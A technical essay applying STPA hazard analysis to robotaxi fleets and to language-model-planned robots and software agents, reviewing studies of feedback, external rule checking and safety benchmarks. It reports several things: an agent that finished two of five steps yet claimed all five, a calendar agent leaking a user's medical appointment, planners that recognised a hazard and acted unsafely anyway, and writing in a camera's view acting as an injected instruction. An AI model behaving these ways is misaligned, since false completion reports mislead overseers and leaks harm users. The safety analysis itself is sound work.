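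Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo says it was responding to the city's request that residents stay off the streets. But the mayor said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

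### Pimentel and Guska's model of the fleet

Juan Pimentel and Gregory Guska of the consultancy Omnex presented a STAMP model of this kind of failure at the same MIT workshop as Negri. *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) dates the blackout to 22 December, but it happened two days earlier, on the 20th, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) confirms. Pimentel and Guska also attribute the standstill partly to a disruption of wireless communication, while Waymo's statement mentions only the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raises lost communications as one possibility but labels it speculation.

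The control structure has a fleet operator at the top, remote operators below it and the cars below them. All commands are sent wirelessly. One version of the model has a single car and a single remote operator. The other has many of each, and the cars can also communicate with one another. Everything else at the junction, including traffic lights, pedestrians and other drivers, is in a separate box that the fleet can monitor but not control.

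The analysis covers four losses: congestion at a junction, blocked emergency responders, crashes, and collisions with pedestrians. The causes include a power cut, a wireless outage, slow communications, reckless drivers, immobilised vehicles and overloaded remote operators.

One of the two extensions to STAMP that Pimentel and Guska describe is a new category, the "inadequate control action", for commands that disrupt traffic or make the service less available. The category is probably unnecessary, because once analysts list congestion as a loss, a command that leads to it is already an unsafe control action. The blackout also shows that inadequate and unsafe control actions are hard to tell apart, since the same stationary car can be a nuisance at one moment and block a fire engine the next.

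The other extension is more useful. It treats camera views as a separate feedback channel. A car's software uses its cameras directly, while a remote operator sees the junction only through pictures the car has sent. STPA never excluded visual feedback, such as a pilot looking out of the window, but drawing it as a separate channel makes it clear that the remote operator's view and advice both depend on wireless, so one outage removes both. Drawing it for Cruise would have led analysts to ask how old the pictures were by the time an operator saw them, and which part of the event the first clip left out.

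The list of unsafe control actions is the weakest part. One entry is "timid driving behavior", which describes a driving style rather than a command in a specific context. A more usable entry would be "the car does not drive on when the junction is clear and it is blocking other traffic". The entries for remote operators all concern wrong advice, such as reporting a green light that is red. None covers advice that comes late or never, which is what Waymo says happened. Overload appears among the causes, but without a matching unsafe control action, the analyst has nowhere to define how long a delay is acceptable. That limit depends on where the car is standing, since a car at the kerb can wait for minutes but one in front of a fire station can't.

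### Rules for when no answer comes

Pimentel and Guska want the cars to have fallback rules for when an expected response does not arrive, but they don't propose any. The two failures show why a single rule would be hard to write. The Cruise car acted on a false record of the collision without waiting for a reply, and it would not have dragged the woman if it had waited. Many of the Waymo cars would have cleared the junctions if they had not waited for confirmation of something their software was already designed to handle.

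| Fallback | Reasonable when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as at a four-way stop | The signal is dark and the junction is clear | Police are directing traffic by hand, or a fire engine is approaching |
| Pull over | The car is blocking a lane and has hit nobody | A person may be under the car or against it |
| Stay put | The car may have hit a person | The car is standing in a junction or blocking emergency vehicles |

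The right fallback therefore depends on why the car sent the request. After a collision, the car should stay stopped until somebody answers, and its request should go to the front of the queue. At a dark traffic light, the car could wait some seconds for an answer, then proceed on its own if the way is clear. Better still, it could send the request before reaching the junction and wait where it blocks nobody. Some cases are difficult under any rule, such as when a car has hit someone and is also blocking the ambulance. A person has to decide those, which is a good reason to avoid filling the operators' queue with requests about dark traffic lights.

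Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests. This adds to each car's process model a fact that the operators had been supplying one junction at a time. It should work for power cuts, but an earthquake or an evacuation could make every car send a request at once about a different problem. The fleet operator also needs to know how long the queue is and to have a threshold at which it stops sending out cars. Every car on the road can add requests to the queue, much as every robot added to Amazon's warehouse could lengthen the delays for the others.

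Smith raises two more problems that would remain. First, remote operators only give advice, which the car's software may reject. An analyst should therefore not draw this advice as a command to the brakes. Second, pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others, so the order in which operators released them mattered. An operator who handles one request at a time can't see that. Pimentel and Guska suggest that the cars could negotiate among themselves, but this too would depend on communications that might have failed.

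### The crash record

In its statement on the blackout, Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. If its cars do reduce injuries, even modestly, that benefit would outweigh an evening of blocked junctions for most road users.

But a count of crashes leaves out a car that delays an ambulance. An average over many miles is also a poor measure of failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Human drivers reacted differently from one another to the dark signals, while Waymo's cars all used the same software and the same pool of operators. Cruise's managers had relied on their overall record when they kept the fleet running the day after the crash, with the same defect in every car.

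For emergencies, a city would want to know how long a car waits for a response when hundreds of others are sending requests too. *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026) reports that at the March hearing, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for such surges. The company also would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" alerts, which would tell cars to keep out of an emergency zone before any of them had to send a request.

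## Published analyses of language-model controllers

As of early December 2026, the English-language literature appears to contain no complete STPA of a robot with a language-model planner. One may exist in Chinese or Japanese, or in a workshop talk that never became a paper. The published work either applies STPA to language models that don't control robots or applies other methods to robots with language-model planners.

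*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool that writes hazard analyses. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses its own 12-cell matrix to check each robot command. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, start from HARA, the car industry's hazard analysis method, but object that it needs a finite list of functions, which a robot that takes open-ended requests doesn't have. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, list STPA as a keyword but don't carry out an STPA analysis. They describe an agent that completes two steps of a five-step task and reports completing all five.

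The closest case involving a robot is Khalastchi's *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026), a short review of a single command given to other researchers' social robot. The robot's language model writes a behaviour tree (a branching script of actions and checks). The robot must go to a bathroom and remind someone to take medication, but a closed door forces a detour. Khalastchi's review method, TRACE, borrows ideas from STPA. The reviewer changes one fact and follows the change through the system. Here, the changed fact is that the person takes the medication during the detour. The published tree has no check before the robot speaks, although the robot's public code includes an action for asking a question. Replanning doesn't help, because it starts only when a step fails, and the robot completes the late reminder without a failure.

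In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action is a reminder given after the person has taken the dose. In the worst case, a forgetful person takes a second dose. A full STPA would also cover the robot failing to give a reminder, and its other commands. Khalastchi worked from the published tree and code, so the robot that the researchers ran may have behaved differently.

### A calendar agent that reveals too much

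*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a software agent, a language model that can call tools. The example agent manages a calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. Whenever the user edits the calendar, the agent resolves any conflicts.

The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the reason. There is no attacker, and all three tools work.

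The team lists the people affected, what they value and how they could lose it. A leak would compromise the user's privacy, and a delay would deprive the other people at the meeting of timely news. The team then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss and derives two requirements. Emails about an event must contain only its essential details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify everyone else attending.

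In this shortened form of STPA, the team goes from losses to requirements without drawing a control structure or checking each command against the four types of unsafe control action.

### Rules outside the model

A requirement to leave out private information still depends on someone judging what is private. Doshi and colleagues don't want to leave this to the language model, so they rewrite the requirements as rules that ordinary software can check. Under the first rule, the details of an event, and anything derived from them, are private to everyone who isn't attending it. The colleagues receiving the email aren't attending the medical appointment, so the email can't mention it, and the software doesn't have to work out that the appointment is sensitive. Under the second rule, an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

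A separate program would intercept every tool call and apply the rules in four ways. In the table, the calendar rules come from Doshi and colleagues, and the kitchen rules are hypothetical.

| Type of rule | Calendar agent | Kitchen robot | What the robot would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | Private data in an email | Carrying a knife near a child | Whether a child is nearby |
| Always require | An email to each attendee after a change | Turning off the hob after cooking | Whether the hob is really off |
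| Allow without asking | The first email about a change | Moving an empty cup | Whether the cup is empty |
| Ask the user | Including private information | Pouring a hot liquid | Whether the liquid is hot |

The calendar already contains most of the facts that its rules depend on, whereas the robot would have to get such facts from its sensors. Even so, someone has to label the calendar's data. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes such labels optional, and the team wants it to require them.

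The strictest policy that Doshi and colleagues suggest blocks all emails once the agent has listed the events. This would contradict their own second rule, because the agent has to list the events to find a conflict and must then send an email about the change. Their other suggestion, hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, avoids this problem.

The team checked the rules in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps in a simplified model, up to a set length. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants with the rules in place. The result depends on correct labels, and the team had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls.

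The second rule also covers only the call, not its effect. If an email bounces, the agent has followed the rule but the attendee doesn't know about the change. An STPA analyst would look for this case among the scenarios in which a controller gives the right command but the result is still wrong.

Three members of the team later helped test such rules more widely in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the requirements in three sets of test tasks for software agents. It found that rules outside the model could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly always with simple checks. When the requirements were only in the model's instructions, agents violated the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The outside rules eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Blocking a call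 may even help an agent complete its task, because it can then try a safe alternative.

The 74% may not carry over to robots, which the team excluded from its wider review of agent tests. One of the team's examples is a rule that an airline's agent may not cancel a flight the customer has already taken. The airline can check its records to see whether the customer took the flight, but a kitchen has no such record of whether a pan is still hot.

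### How far a robot skill resembles a tool call

Some developers already present robot skills to the planner as tools. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which the model calls navigation and grasping much as a coding agent calls a program to run a test. Each call has a name and arguments, so software outside the model can refuse it. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a language model planned search missions for a drone and a ground rover. Adding enforcement outside the model increased the number of scenarios with deliberate faults that the system blocked from none to all eight, without blocking any of the 12 normal scenarios.

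The comparison becomes less useful once the skill has started. Changing a calendar entry takes a moment, so a check beforehand is usually enough. Carrying a pan across a kitchen might take half a minute, and a child could walk in partway through. The robot in *BT-Agent* (2026) therefore rechecks a skill's safety conditions throughout its execution. Most skills can also be stopped too soon or continued for too long, which hardly applies to changing a calendar entry.

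Cancelling a skill also takes time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) distinguishes between requesting a cancellation, accepting it and completing it. Even a prompt stop may leave the arm holding a hot pan over someone. Under the rules in *RegenHarness* (2026), a physical robot's arm can't start another skill until it has confirmed that it is stopped or holding safely.

A skill can also partly succeed. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code that shows whether it succeeded. A gripper has no equivalent, and Wang and colleagues point out that it may have caught only the rim of the cup. Something therefore has to judge each attempt. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the judge is right with probability $\alpha$, and the robot makes up to $k$ attempts. The probability that the step succeeds and the judge accepts it is

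$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\alpha$$

where $r$ is the probability that the judge orders another attempt. Take a task with ten steps, an 85% success rate per attempt and up to five attempts at each step. Without a judge or retries, the robot completes the task 20% of the time. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, this rises to 82%. A judge no better than a coin toss lowers it to 14%.

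However, this formula does not account for harm from unnecessary retries. With the 90% judge, 8.5% of first attempts succeed but are retried. Over ten steps, the robot will more likely than not repeat at least one action that had already worked. That could matter a lot if the action is handing someone a dose of medicine, though it hardly matters for picking up a cup.

Software agents can also repeat an action by mistake. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) lists five things that may have happened when a request gets no clear answer: the service did nothing, acted once, acted late, did part of the work or acted more than once. The remedy is to give each request a unique key. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without repeating the action, so the agent can safely resend the request until it gets an answer.

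Robots can use such keys for messages, but Gao and colleagues point out that reliable messages can't guarantee that a physical effect happens exactly once. If a robot's computer crashes while the robot is pouring detergent, the key can show that the pouring began but not how much detergent is in the sink. *ADF-EA* (2026) formally describes the worst case, in which the controller's observations are the same whether or not the action worked. The planner then can't tell whether trying again is necessary or would be a harmful repetition, so it may have to ask a person.

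Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *HoloAgent-0* that physical effects are also harder to reverse. The calendar agent can move the meeting back to noon, but a robot can't restore a cup it has broken. This is only a difference of degree, because the calendar agent can't take back its email either.

### A robot planned from the cloud

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analyse the security of a wheeled or tracked robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. The design is generic, and they didn't test it on a real robot.

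The robot has its own sensors, computer and motor controller. A nearby server receives the user's request and turns camera images into a description of the scene. It combines the request and description with earlier context and safety rules, and sends everything to a language model run by an outside company. The model returns a plan. A program on the server, the orchestrator, matches the plan to the available skills and sends commands to the robot over a wireless link.

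The team draws a data-flow diagram, which shows how data move between programs, data stores and outside parties. They mark two trust boundaries, one around the server and one around the robot, and find six points where data cross them. The last column of the table adds a question an STPA analyst could ask about the same link.

| Crossing | Data that cross | Question for an STPA analyst |
|---|---|---|
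| User and server | Requests, status reports | Can the user tell when the robot has misunderstood? |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts, plans | When would each planned step be unsafe? |
| Outside camera and server | Images | Are the images recent enough for the decision? |
| Outside services and the server or model | Facts such as maps or weather | What does the robot do if a fact is out of date? |
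| Server and robot | Commands, action status, sensor readings | What does the robot do if the next command never arrives? |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement, sensing | Which changes can the sensors not detect? |

At each crossing, the team applies STRIDE, a standard checklist of security threats such as false identities, altered data and blocked services. The team then traces three paths from an outside input to an unsafe movement.

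On the most direct path from the user to the robot, nothing independently checks whether the plan is safe. The orchestrator sends out any correctly formatted plan, so safety depends on the model, which the team treats as untrusted. One of the team's examples is a correctly formatted plan that orders top speed in a confined space. A model could produce such a plan by mistake, which could cause an accident without an attacker. Designers could add an outside check here, as in *Physical Agentic AI*.

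Writing in a camera's view can also act as an instruction, because the server turns the image into text, which the model reads along with its instructions. An STPA analyst could easily miss this path because camera images are feedback in a control structure. The analyst would check whether the images are missing, late or wrong, but might not consider that they could work as commands.

The third path runs through outside services that the model consults while planning. The server has no record of these exchanges, so it can't check the information behind a plan. The design also lacks tamper-evident logs, so investigators might not be able to tell after an accident whether the user, the model, a sensor or the network was responsible.

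### What each diagram leaves out

The data-flow diagram includes an arrow for action status, from the robot to the orchestrator. Nagaraja and colleagues consider what would happen if someone altered this message so that a failed manoeuvre appeared to have succeeded. But a skill that reports success whenever its motion finishes could send the same false message without any tampering. STRIDE has no category for a message that is authentic but wrong. The team also examines the data that cross each boundary, so they have no arrow to examine for a sensor reading that the designers never thought to send.

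The status arrow also stops at the orchestrator. The status message might reach the language model through the server's session memory, which the server uses to write the next prompt, but the study doesn't specify this. In a control structure, the language model would be a controller, so the analyst would have to find a feedback channel to it or record that there is none.

Running the language model on the robot would remove some of the network links, and some of the security threats with them. It wouldn't help the model detect whether the cup is in the gripper, because that depends on what the status message contains, which the study also doesn't specify. The data-flow diagram would show the word "done", a measurement of how far the gripper closed and a photograph of the cup as the same arrow, but a planner that received only "done" couldn't detect that the cup was still on the counter.

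## What robot skills report back to language-model planners

When a skill finishes, some planners receive nothing, some receive a yes or no, and others receive new images and measurements of what the arm did. Even a detailed report may be wrong or leave out damage, and the planner may choose a dangerous step even when the report is accurate.

### SayCan and Inner Monologue

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early robot with a language-model planner. Google tested it in an office kitchen, where it fetched drinks and snacks, threw away cans and brought people sponges.

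Each of SayCan's skills has a short description, such as "pick up the apple", and gets two scores. The language model estimates how likely the description is to be a useful next step for the request. A separate network uses the camera image to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest result:

$$\text{next skill} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

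Here $i$ is the request, $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ is the current state, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. If no apple is in view, the second factor should be low, so SayCan is unlikely to try to pick one up.

Both scores rate the next step without checking whether the last one worked. When a skill ends, SayCan adds its description to the list of steps that the language model reads, even if the skill failed. It then scores all the skills again, and continues until the model chooses "done". After a missed grasp, the list still includes "pick up the coke can", so the model will probably favour bringing the can to the user. Leveson and Thomas single out this flaw of assuming that a command worked. The feasibility score might block the next step if the gripper is visibly empty, but the list would still be wrong. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the planner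 may lack the feedback it needs if a skill fails or the scene changes.

In a real kitchen, SayCan planned 81% of 101 requests correctly but completed only 60%. With added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly and completed a third of them. Human raters judged which attempts succeeded by watching the robot, but the language model had no equivalent information.

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) gave the planner some of this information as text. After each skill, a detector reports whether it succeeded. The planner can also receive a list of objects in the scene and ask a person questions. The team compared this design with SayCan in 120 kitchen trials, and in some of them people deliberately made the skills fail.

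| Kitchen trials | SayCan | With a success signal | With a success signal and object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 31% | 49% | 60% |
| Moving and grasping, with interference | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The success signal lets the planner repeat a failed step, and the object list helps it choose a different step. However, in the kitchen a person supplied the object list, so these results don't show how well an automatic version would have worked.

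Reporting why a skill failed can also help the planner. In one test, the robot couldn't lift a purple block because the team had made it too heavy. A planner told only that the grasp had failed might keep trying. Given the hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one.

Huang and colleagues also found new kinds of failure. The detector could miss a success, causing a needless retry, or report a success that hadn't happened. Sometimes the planner ignored correct feedback and chose objects that weren't there.

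When a person typed or said "please stop", the planner responded with "done", although nobody had given it an example of this. This would be a poor emergency stop, because the language model has to interpret the request correctly and, unless something else interrupts the current skill, the stop takes effect only when the planner next chooses a step.

### A drone that replans only after a failure

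In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a drone that calls its language model as rarely as possible. Before the flight, the model receives the request, the drone's state and a list of detected objects with their positions. It returns a complete list of commands, such as taking off to 5 metres, then flying forward 3 metres. An ordinary program carries out the commands in order and calls the model again only if one fails.

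This keeps a slow and sometimes unreliable model out of the flight controls, but a successful command never prompts the planner to check the scene. Uysal and colleagues warn that an undetected failure can spoil the rest of the mission. They also note that the drone can respond to a moving target only when a command fails. A drone sent to a person's position could arrive after the person has moved and still count the flight as a success.

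A separate safety layer checks each movement command against a horizontal boundary and an altitude range. If a command would cross the boundary, the layer cancels it and sends the planner a failure report. If a command would take the drone too high or too low, the layer changes the altitude to the nearest permitted value, and Uysal and colleagues describe no report of this change. (Elsewhere they describe the layer as rejecting such commands.)

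Silently reducing a command instead of rejecting it could cause an accident. Suppose the plan is for a drone to climb to 60 metres and fly over a building, but the altitude limit is 50 metres. Rejecting the climb would interrupt the plan. If the safety layer reduced the climb without reporting the change, the program would treat the climb as successful and then fly the drone into the building. The limit would have worked as designed, but the next step depended on a height the drone never reached. Uysal and colleagues have tested the system only in simulation and call their results preliminary.

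### Measuring the movement and checking the result

*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes KnowBody, a system that gives the planner much more feedback. The planner, a vision-language model called GPT-6, sends positions and gripper commands to a program that moves a real robot arm, with no learned skills between the planner and the arm. After each batch of movements, the planner receives the program's status, the movement the arm actually made and new camera images.

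KnowBody uses this evidence to check whether the arm made the requested movement, whether the arm and tool responded as expected, and whether the intended effect occurred. For example, if the camera shows no ink from a marker, the marker may not have touched the paper, may have shifted in the gripper, or may be dry, or the ink may be hidden from view. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the message "failed" alone would not distinguish them. When the cameras can't show the effect, KnowBody records it as unknown instead of assuming that nothing happened.

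At important moments, such as a grasp, a release or a claim that the task is complete, KnowBody makes a separate call to a model that checks the result. This checker receives fixed criteria, the relevant images, the measured movement and any unresolved evidence against success. It doesn't receive the planner's account of the step, so a mistaken account can't influence it. Confirming a grasp doesn't count as confirming the whole task. But the planner and the checker may be the same model, so both could misread an image in the same way.

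With KnowBody, GPT-6 completed 12 of 16 trials, compared with 4 of 16 using a standard agent program. The tasks were placing a toy duck in a box, pushing an apple, writing a digit and pouring water. The test was small, and it doesn't show how much the checker contributed, because KnowBody also gives the model information about the arm's geometry. The extra information takes time to process, and successful pouring trials needed 67 model decisions on average.

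### The feedback channels compared

The table shows what each planner sends and receives.

| System | What goes down | What comes up | When it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | The name of one skill | Nothing to the language model; feasibility scores to the program that picks the skill | Before each step |
| Inner Monologue | The name of one skill | Success or failure, objects in the scene, a person's answers | After each step, or when the planner asks |
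| PEACE | A complete list of flight commands | The drone's state and detected objects, and a report if a command fails | Before the flight, and after a failure |
| KnowBody | Positions and gripper commands | Status, measured movement and images, and a separate check of the result | After each batch of movements, with the check at important moments |

None of these systems has a dedicated report for harm caused by a command it carried out. PEACE reports commands that would cross its boundary, and KnowBody's program rejects movements that would exceed a joint limit or make the arm hit itself, but both checks happen before a command takes effect. KnowBody's images might show a broken glass afterwards, but the model would have to detect it.

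Other designs connect learned models more directly. *Hi Robot* (2025) arranges vision-language-action models in a hierarchy to follow open-ended instructions. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two industry models that divide the work inside one policy. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, one component predicts the next subtask and another generates the movements. Nvidia's GR00T combines a vision-language module with one that produces actions. If the upper part of such a system receives the camera images, it may not need a success signal from the lower part. But it then has to judge the result from the images, which, as Gao and colleagues point out, can show an object's shape while leaving its weight, friction or contact with the gripper uncertain.

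In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting a robot into layers lets a planner apply common-sense rules that people can read, while a lower controller keeps the movements physically possible. They warn that if the layers represent the situation differently or work at different speeds, they can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. This is a position paper without experiments, but PEACE provides plausible examples. After an unreported altitude change, the height in the plan would differ from the drone's actual height. If a target moved during the flight, the plan would still contain its old position.

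Sinha and colleagues also give an example of why a robot needs to remember earlier events. Once someone has loosened a container's lid, gripping the lid is unsafe, even several steps later. A skill that loosened the lid could truthfully report "success", but that report would not include the information the planner needs to avoid the lid later. Learned links between layers might carry more of this information, but they consider it an open question how to train the links to do so reliably.

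### Successful tasks that broke a safety requirement

An accurate success signal can still leave out a hazard, as in the *ForesightSafety-VLA* test with the hot zone. Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens in SafeStage, a set of 97 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a goal, a hazard, at least one safe way to reach the goal and at least one direct but unsafe way.

In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot moves the can without first removing the bottle, the bottle will fall. An ordinary test would still record a success because the can ends up on the plate. SafeStage checks the goal and the safety requirement separately.

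The team tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that also predict how the scene will change, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy. None had training specific to SafeStage. Each policy attempted every task 30 times with each type of instruction, for a total of 11,640 attempts per type. With the ordinary instructions, the policies completed 33.74% of attempts, 9.84% safely and 23.90% while breaking the safety requirement. This means 70.84% of the successes were unsafe.

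Luo and colleagues assign each task to the earliest stage at which the hazard should change the robot's behaviour. The last column is calculated from the results they got with the ordinary instructions.

| Stage | Tasks | Example of a hazard | Completed | Completed safely | Successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27 | A bottle rests on the can that the robot must move | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
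| During | 40 | The robot knocks over a stack of cans while carrying an apple | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After | 30 | An orange dropped from too high bounces or rolls off the plate | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |

Hazards after completion arise partly because the goal check can record a success while the orange is still moving. SafeStage therefore holds the robot still and monitors the scene for another five seconds. A skill that waited before signaling success could catch some of these cases, but waiting would not reveal that the arm had passed too close to a pair of glasses on the way.

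Policies that completed more tasks didn't have a much lower share of unsafe successes. Cosmos3 completed the most, at 52%, but about 71% of its successes were unsafe, close to the average. GR00T had the fewest violations after completion, but it completed only 11% of attempts, so it may simply have reached the final stage less often.

The team also added a general reminder to complete the task safely and avoid unnecessary hazards. Safe completions rose from 9.84% to 10.11%, a difference small enough to be chance. Specific warnings, such as not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe, lowered total completions to 22.02% and safe completions to 5.91%. The policies might have handled the longer instructions badly, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

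Every task contains a deliberate hazard, so these figures don't estimate how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary kitchen. The tests also have no separate planner, and "success" means only that the simulator's check of the goal passed. But a skill that used the same check to report to a planner would have correctly reported success in every unsafe completion.

Adding a safety signal would not be easy either. SafeStage's safety checks use exact positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator, which the policies don't receive. The checks' results closely matched the judgments of people who watched videos of 240 attempts, but a real robot would have to estimate the same facts from its sensors.

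### When the check itself is wrong

A designer might use a vision-language model to check each step from camera images. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation with a conventional planning program that represents the world as true-or-false facts. The vision-language model answers questions before each action about whether it is possible, and afterwards about its effects, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" If an answer doesn't match the plan, the model checks the whole scene again and the program makes a new plan.

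The team compared this approach with letting a vision-language model choose the actions directly. They averaged the results over five openly available models.

| Tasks | The model checks, a program plans | The model plans directly |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking coloured blocks | 46% completed | 9% completed |
| Household tasks | 5% completed | 34% completed |

Checking worked much better for the blocks, where everything was in view and questions such as whether one block was on another were easy to answer. In the household tasks, even the strongest models were wrong more than 10% of the time when asked whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. GPT-5.2 also did better with the blocks than in the household tasks.

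Small error rates add up because an attempt can require as many as 120 answers. If each answer were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 120 would be right in 30% of attempts. At 95% accuracy, this falls to about 0.2%. The program can sometimes recover from a mistake by checking the scene again, but Merler and colleagues found that a single wrong answer can make an attempt fail.

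Most of the failures came from the questions asked before an action, not those about its effects. A wrong "no" could leave the program without a workable plan, while a wrong "yes" led it to attempt the same impossible action repeatedly. The simulator rejected these attempts and left the scene unchanged, but a real arm would have moved, so a wrong "yes" could be more dangerous than it appears in the results. The two sets of questions overlap, because holding a bowl is both the effect of picking it up and a condition for putting it down.

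The direct planner did better on the household tasks, but not necessarily because it used the images better. When the team replaced the images with blank ones in a test with one of the models, success fell from 16% to 4% on the block tasks but stayed at 24% on the household tasks. The planner still received a written goal, a list of possible actions and some information about objects out of view. Merler and colleagues think it relied on what it had learned from text about how household tasks normally go. Such expectations can be right most of the time but wrong when an object is not in its usual place.

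### Planners that identified the hazard and continued

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives planners simulated tasks such as watering a plant near a power strip or lighting a candle near flour. The planner has to name the type of hazard and choose the robot's actions, so its output shows whether it identified the hazard before acting. In the main version, it can also ask a person for help.

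One task is to cut fruit when a person is in danger from the knife. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B each identified the danger in all 100 attempts, but cut the fruit every time without asking for help, and every attempt ended in an unsafe state. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, but asked for help in 88 attempts and completed 80 safely.

The first two models had already identified the danger, so more feedback about the person would not have prevented their failures. In STPA's terms, the relevant part of the process model was correct, but the control algorithm still produced an unsafe command. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but in 2026 *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* found a similar gap between recognising a danger and acting on it.

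Feedback could have helped with a different mistake, a missing step in the plan. In a text-only version of the watering task, GPT-4o mini identified the electrical hazard in all 100 attempts. In 52 of them, its first plan told the robot to put the power strip somewhere safe but left out the step of picking it up. The robot still watered the plant in 32 of those attempts, and all 52 ended in an unsafe state. A rule against pouring until a check confirmed that the strip had moved would have stopped the robot from watering beside it.

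With images, and with the watering can placed where it was easier to grasp, GPT-4o mini's completion rate rose from 64% to 100%, but its rate of safe completion fell from 36% to zero. A developer who measured only completion would have missed the drop in safety.

Safety instructions had mixed effects here too. On four tasks, explicit instructions to avoid the hazard made all three models end in a safe state more often. Qwen 7B's safe completions rose from 19% to 47%, but GPT-4o's fell from 59% to 21% because it more often avoided the danger without finishing the task.

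Asking for help also didn't solve every problem. GPT-4o made 168 requests in the 88 fruit-cutting attempts where it asked for help, and 80 of those requests were repeats. Many of the attempts with repeated requests also contained errors in planning the arm's movement. In a separate task, it asked for help seven times and still failed to put down a knife. A person can remove a hazard without fixing the reason the arm can't reach its target, so the planner also needs information about what the help changed.

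A program outside the planner could refuse to cut whenever the planner reports a danger to a person. This would have blocked every unsafe cut by GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B, if the program waited for confirmation that the person was safe. But hazard reports can be false alarms. When GPT-4o had to light a candle with no flour nearby, it initially reported a fire hazard in 88 of 100 attempts. It lit the candle safely every time, and a similar rule would have stopped it.

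## A worked STPA of a kitchen robot

The STPA below is an original example with a hypothetical robot. Its times and distances are assumptions unless a source is named for a measurement. The robot has wheels, one arm and a camera. Its owner asks it to clear the kitchen counter, heat a pan of water that is already on the electric hob, and fetch a colander from the pantry.

The planner is a vision-language model that takes 3 seconds to make each decision. It can give six commands: navigate, pick, place, burner on, burner off and stop. At the start, it receives a picture of the kitchen and writes a list of the objects and their locations. After that, it receives only "done" or "failed" from each skill and updates the list to match. This is little feedback, although SayCan's language model received less.

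### Losses, hazards and control structure

The losses are injury or death, and damage to the home. An unfinished task would annoy the owner, but it is not counted as a loss because that would mostly add entries about minor problems such as cold water. Three hazards can lead to the two losses.

| Hazard | What it means | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable object | A burner is on with something flammable on it or close to it | Keep flammable things at least 30 cm from a lit burner |
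| Unwatched burner | A burner is on, and nobody and nothing that could switch it off in time is watching it | Give every lit burner a watcher that can switch it off in time |
| Arm near a person | The arm, or what it holds, moves too close to someone | Stop the arm before it touches anyone |

A robot that lights a burner and then goes to look for a colander would be repeating a common human mistake. According to the U.S. Fire Administration, unattended equipment is the leading specific factor in US home cooking fires that spread beyond the pan, accounting for 37% of them. The NC Office of State Fire Marshal links it to 31% of reported home cooking fires but 48% of the deaths.

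| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Tasks, corrections, a stop button | What the owner can see and hear |
| Planner | The six commands | "Done" or "failed" |
| Skills | Target positions for the arm, gripper and wheels | Camera images, joint positions, gripper width |
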